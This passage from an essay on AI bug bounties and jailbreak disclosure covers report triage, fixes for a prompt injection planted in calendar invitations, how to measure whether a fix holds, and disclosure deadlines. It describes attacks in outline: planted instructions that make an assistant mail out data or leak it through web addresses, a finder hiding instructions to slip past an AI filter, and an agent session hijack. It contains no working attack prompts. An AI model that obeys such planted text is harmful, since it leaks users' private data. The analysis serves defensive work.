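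Automated triage could save the most time. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the invalid reports in the example and wrongly removes 10% of the valid ones. Triagers would have 36 valid and 36 invalid reports left, which would take 180 hours to check, or five hours per valid report. The vendor would lose four valid reports a month, probably the most unusual ones, because a filter trained on old reports would have had no examples like them. Finders should therefore be able to appeal to a person. If the filter is itself a language model, a dishonest finder could also hide instructions in her report to let it through.

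Asking for longer and better reports can backfire, because AI can easily make a report long and polished. OpenAI pays extra for report quality, while Google now prefers concise reports with only what is needed to reproduce the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google's approach seems better suited to AI-written reports, unless OpenAI's reviewers already ignore the padding.

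For attacks on AI agents, a vendor could give each finder two test accounts and put a long random code in the second. If her attack makes that account's agent reveal the code, a program can confirm the leak without an expert, since no model could have guessed the code. This wouldn't help someone who stumbles on a stranger's data, as Uzonyi believed he had. For those reports, the vendor could ask for the conversation's identifier, which someone who had invented the conversation wouldn't have. Staff could then look up the record before debating whether the flaw is reproducible.

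## Fixing a reported flaw and deciding what to publish

After confirming a report, a vendor has to decide what to change. Adding one missing check closed the invoice bug for every customer. An AI assistant that follows instructions hidden in a calendar invitation is harder to fix, and the vendor may need several changes because no single one is sure to stop every version of the attack.

### Six ways to respond

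The table applies six responses to the calendar attack. The speeds are rough estimates for a product that runs on the vendor's own servers.

| Response | In the calendar case | Speed | Side effect | Check for variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the surrounding software | Keep strangers' invitation text away from the model | Hours to days | The assistant misses useful details | Plant the text in emails, files and web pages instead |
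| Restrict a tool | Ask the user before sending mail | Hours to days | Interruptions, and users who always click yes | Look for other tools that can carry data out |
| Add or retrain a filter | Block text that looks like planted instructions | Days to weeks | Blocks some harmless text | Try methods absent from the filter's training data |
| Retrain the model | Teach it to ignore such instructions | Weeks to months | May refuse or perform worse elsewhere | The same, plus the model's general tests |
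| Monitor use | Watch for mail sent just after the assistant reads an invitation | Days | Some victims lose data first; staff may see private data | Stage attacks and count the alarms |
| Withdraw the feature | Turn off calendar access | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses it | Confirm that no other product has the same access |

The first two responses can work however the attacker words the instruction. If the assistant can't send mail until the user clicks a button, a cleverer instruction won't help the attacker unless she finds another way to get the data out, such as a web address that contains the stolen text. Engineers can list and close those routes, but they can't list and block every possible wording of an attack.

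Changes of this kind can be quick. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined conventional security flaws with a hijack of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. Under certain conditions, an attacker could control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Retraining a large model takes longer than that, so OpenAI probably fixed the conventional flaws the attack relied on. The center also had the advantage of working directly with OpenAI, which most people who find flaws don't have.

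A new filter took longer for Fable 5, with Anthropic training and testing it between June 12, 2026, when the government restricted the model, and July 1, when the model returned. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only low-risk material. Widening this safety margin also covers variants that nobody has reported, but users get more refusals. Anthropic softens the effect by passing blocked requests to an older model instead of leaving them unanswered.

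Engineers can easily overestimate how well a filter or a retrained model fixes a flaw. Suppose they reword the reported prompt 1,000 times, train on 900 versions and test on the other 100. The result will look excellent because the 100 closely resemble the 900. A harder test uses a whole method that was left out of training. For example, engineers could train only on English prompts and test on other languages. The vendor should also let the finder attack the new version, since she probably tried other ideas before she found the one she reported.

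### What counts as fixed

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to UK Tech News' *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). A vendor therefore can't wait for every jailbreak to fail before calling one fixed. It can only say how often the reported attack still succeeds and what the attacker gets when it does.

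A fix that leaves an attack with a 2% success rate may be adequate for a chatbot but not for an assistant that reads email. Suppose a change cuts the rate from 40% to 2%, and that attempts are independent. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot from her own account would then need 50 tries on average instead of 2.5. If the vendor also suspends accounts after ten failed attempts, her chance of succeeding before suspension falls from 99.4% (1 − 0.6^10) to 18% (1 − 0.98^10). But a planted instruction that works 2% of the time can still hijack many assistants if the attacker emails it widely.

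By the formula used earlier for fruitless jailbreak searches, a vendor must run a single prompt about 3,000 times without a success to be 95% confident that it works less than 0.1% of the time. If the vendor also tries 60 new variants and none works, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such variants work, but only for the kinds of variant its testers think of.

Anthropic says its new filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. That leaves a similar gap, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic also says that what the model reveals when the filter fails isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Whether the fix is adequate depends on that claim as much as on the percentage.

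Even with ordinary software, people disagree about whether a flaw has been fixed. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, often exchanges several messages with a vendor before they agree. The hardest cases involve code that outsiders can't inspect, and they can't inspect most commercial AI models either.

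If a finder comes back with a reworded attack, the vendor can decide whether to pay again by checking whether its fix for the first attack also stops the new one. If it does, the new report is a duplicate. If it doesn't, the fix was too narrow, and the report deserves a reward. This rule makes careless fixes expensive for the vendor, but it also tempts finders to save up variants and submit one after each fix. The vendor could limit that by paying the full reward only for a new method and a smaller one for a variant of a known method. It could also pay the original finder a fixed fee to test the fix before release.

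In 2020, Project Zero began adding incomplete fixes to the original report for deadline purposes instead of filing them as new vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. A variant can reasonably count as a new flaw when the vendor decides what to pay, but as the original flaw when the vendor asks for more time.

### Nondisclosure agreements and deadlines

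Finders in Anthropic's biology program may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express consent to reveal any jailbreak, even a resolved one, or details of the safeguards and models they tested, but Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the nondisclosure agreement for OpenAI's biology program covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

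Anthropic's policy for ordinary security flaws is more liberal. Anthropic supports finders' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also tells finders to wait for written notice, and the policy sets no deadline for sending it.

Software researchers usually set a deadline for the vendor. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install it. If the vendor released a patch on day 47, for example, the team published on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team normally published on day 90, although it could allow 14 more days for a patch that was nearly ready.

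On November 13, 2026, Project Zero replaced this with a fixed deadline of 90 days from the report, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich writes that attackers can now use AI to work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so extra secrecy after the patch gives users a false sense of safety.

Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would also shorten its disclosure deadline for flaws it finds in other people's software. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent on January 1, 2027. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after seven days. Anthropic generally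 waits 30 days after a patch is released before giving full technical details. The policy generally does not apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

By contrast, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no default disclosure deadline for flaws OpenAI finds in others' software, on the grounds that complex bugs may need more time and closer cooperation.

| Flaws covered | When the details can become public |
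|---|---|
| Biology jailbreaks of Anthropic's models | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Biology jailbreaks of OpenAI's models | Under a nondisclosure agreement, with no general release after a fix |
| Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | At a time coordinated with Anthropic |
| Flaws that earn $10,000 or more in Google's main bounty | At least 30 days after the fix, for reports from December 2026 |
| Flaws Project Zero finds | After 90 days, falling to 30 by January 2028 |
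| Serious flaws Anthropic finds in others' software | After 30 days or a patch, whichever is first, from January 2027 |
| Flaws OpenAI finds in others' software | No default deadline |

### Why Anthropic chose 30 days

Anthropic says the old deadline assumed that people fix bugs slowly and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug in the meantime. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the company says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that models can also help write the fixes. Google reports a similar change in its main bounty, which now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that increase must come from the larger number of reports overall, so it doesn't measure how much more likely rediscovery has become for any one bug.

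If others find a given bug at a constant rate, once every T days on average, the chance that someone else finds it within D days is 1 − e^(−D/T). If T is 300 days, the chance is 26% over 90 days and 10% over 30. If AI tools cut T to 60 days, those chances rise to 78% and 39%. Keeping the flaw secret for long would then mostly hide it from users, who could otherwise protect themselves.

But a shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that fixing a serious bug took two weeks on average, and that several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November 2, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. The two-week average presumably leaves out unfixed bugs, so it is a poor guide to how long those will take. According to ITPro, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins responded to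 Project Zero's change by warning that maintainers would burn out and give up.

Anthropic has also struggled to keep to its old deadline. In June, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had gone unpublished for more than 90 days. Under its new policy, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on overdue reports of serious bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. The extra time probably protected some users, but a deadline puts less pressure on maintainers if they expect it to be extended.

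Project Zero's gradual schedule seems the better way to reach a 30-day deadline. Vendors told the team that a sudden cut could lead them to fix the bugs Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones, or to stop trying to meet a deadline they couldn't make.

### For and against secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that a published jailbreak can do harm before the vendor fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who oppose broad nondisclosure agreements, accept this. But it justifies silence only until the fix, and both biology programs require more secrecy than that.

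A company can give two reasons for staying silent after it fixes a flaw. A blocked prompt may still help attackers write a variant or attack another vendor's model. If the model's answer contained instructions for a weapon, blocking the prompt doesn't make that answer safe to publish. Both are good reasons to withhold the exact prompt and the answers, but a finder could still say which model failed, when, and in what general way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would let finders notify governments and, after a fix or a set period, describe their work in general terms.

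One reason to treat biology jailbreaks differently from software flaws is that publishing them does less to help the people at risk. When Anthropic publishes a flaw in a web server, the server's operators can switch it off or protect it. But members of the public can't protect themselves from a stranger who uses a published biology jailbreak. Publication helps them only indirectly, by putting pressure on the vendor.

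That pressure is still valuable, because a vendor that can keep every failure secret has less reason to hurry. Customers and regulators also can't tell whether it received two successful jailbreaks last year or 200. A vendor might object that naming and counting failures punishes the companies that look hardest for them, but it could reduce that problem by also publishing how much testing it paid for.

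Secrecy can also backfire, because finders who reject confidentiality terms may post their jailbreaks online, where attackers can use them before the vendor has a fix. Anthropic relaxed confidentiality in another program in May 2026, when it let the companies testing its Mythos model share the threats they discovered with outsiders, including governments and the media, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

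### Whether rediscovery matters as much for models

According to The Decoder, the security specialist Himanshu Anand lists four assumptions behind the 90-day deadline: the finder is probably alone, anyone else who finds the bug will take their time, the vendor has a head start on the patch, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack. He argues that AI has undermined all four for software. His argument applies only partly to flaws in AI models.

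Keeping a reported jailbreak secret often protects few people, because someone who never finds it can easily find another that does the same damage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Secrecy may last much longer for the best-protected models, where earlier tests took thousands of hours to produce a single universal jailbreak.

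Attackers can use AI to search for attack prompts day and night. If the model is hosted, however, they have to search on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can notice the attempts and suspend their accounts. Someone looking for bugs in open-source code, by contrast, can work unobserved.

The time a vendor needs to fix a flaw before it is published depends on the type of fix. Thirty days would have been enough for Fable 5's new filter, but could easily be too short for retraining a model.

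When a vendor fixes a hosted model, attackers have no patch to study and users have nothing to install. Waiting 30 days after a fix to publish the details, as Anthropic does for software, is therefore less useful. The vendor still needs time to test whether variants of the attack still work, because publishing the method behind a partly fixed jailbreak shows attackers where to start. Old copies of a downloadable model may stay vulnerable indefinitely.

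Anthropic's reason for the 30-day deadline therefore applies well to agent hijacks and to jailbreaks of weakly protected models. It applies less to a rare jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon, where secrecy may keep the method from attackers. Even then, the case for hiding the method doesn't justify silence about the safeguard's failure.

### The British guidance and a partial disclosure

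In September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre published joint guidance on programs that collect *safeguard bypasses*, their term for ways around a model's protections. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* examines how far practices for disclosing software flaws can be adapted to AI. According to Professional Security, it draws partly on the institute's work as a judge in Gray Swan's agent contest.

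Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies support programs through which the public can report jailbreaks, though its title could suggest that they want finders to publish them. The agencies recommend a clear scope, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs. They also advise vendors to review their own safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses they find before opening a program, which avoids paying outsiders for flaws the vendor's own staff could have found.

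The agencies warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that a program doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave open how vendors should repair the weaknesses, how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used, and how public the programs should be.

Project Zero has tried an approach that could help with the last question. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would disclose the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but hold back the technical details.

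AI companies could do something similar for jailbreaks. For each report, they could publish the date, the affected model and the severity, then add the date of the fix and how often the attack worked before and after it. Attackers would learn little from this, since they already assume that jailbreaks exist. Companies could keep the prompt and the model's answers private for as long as they remain dangerous.
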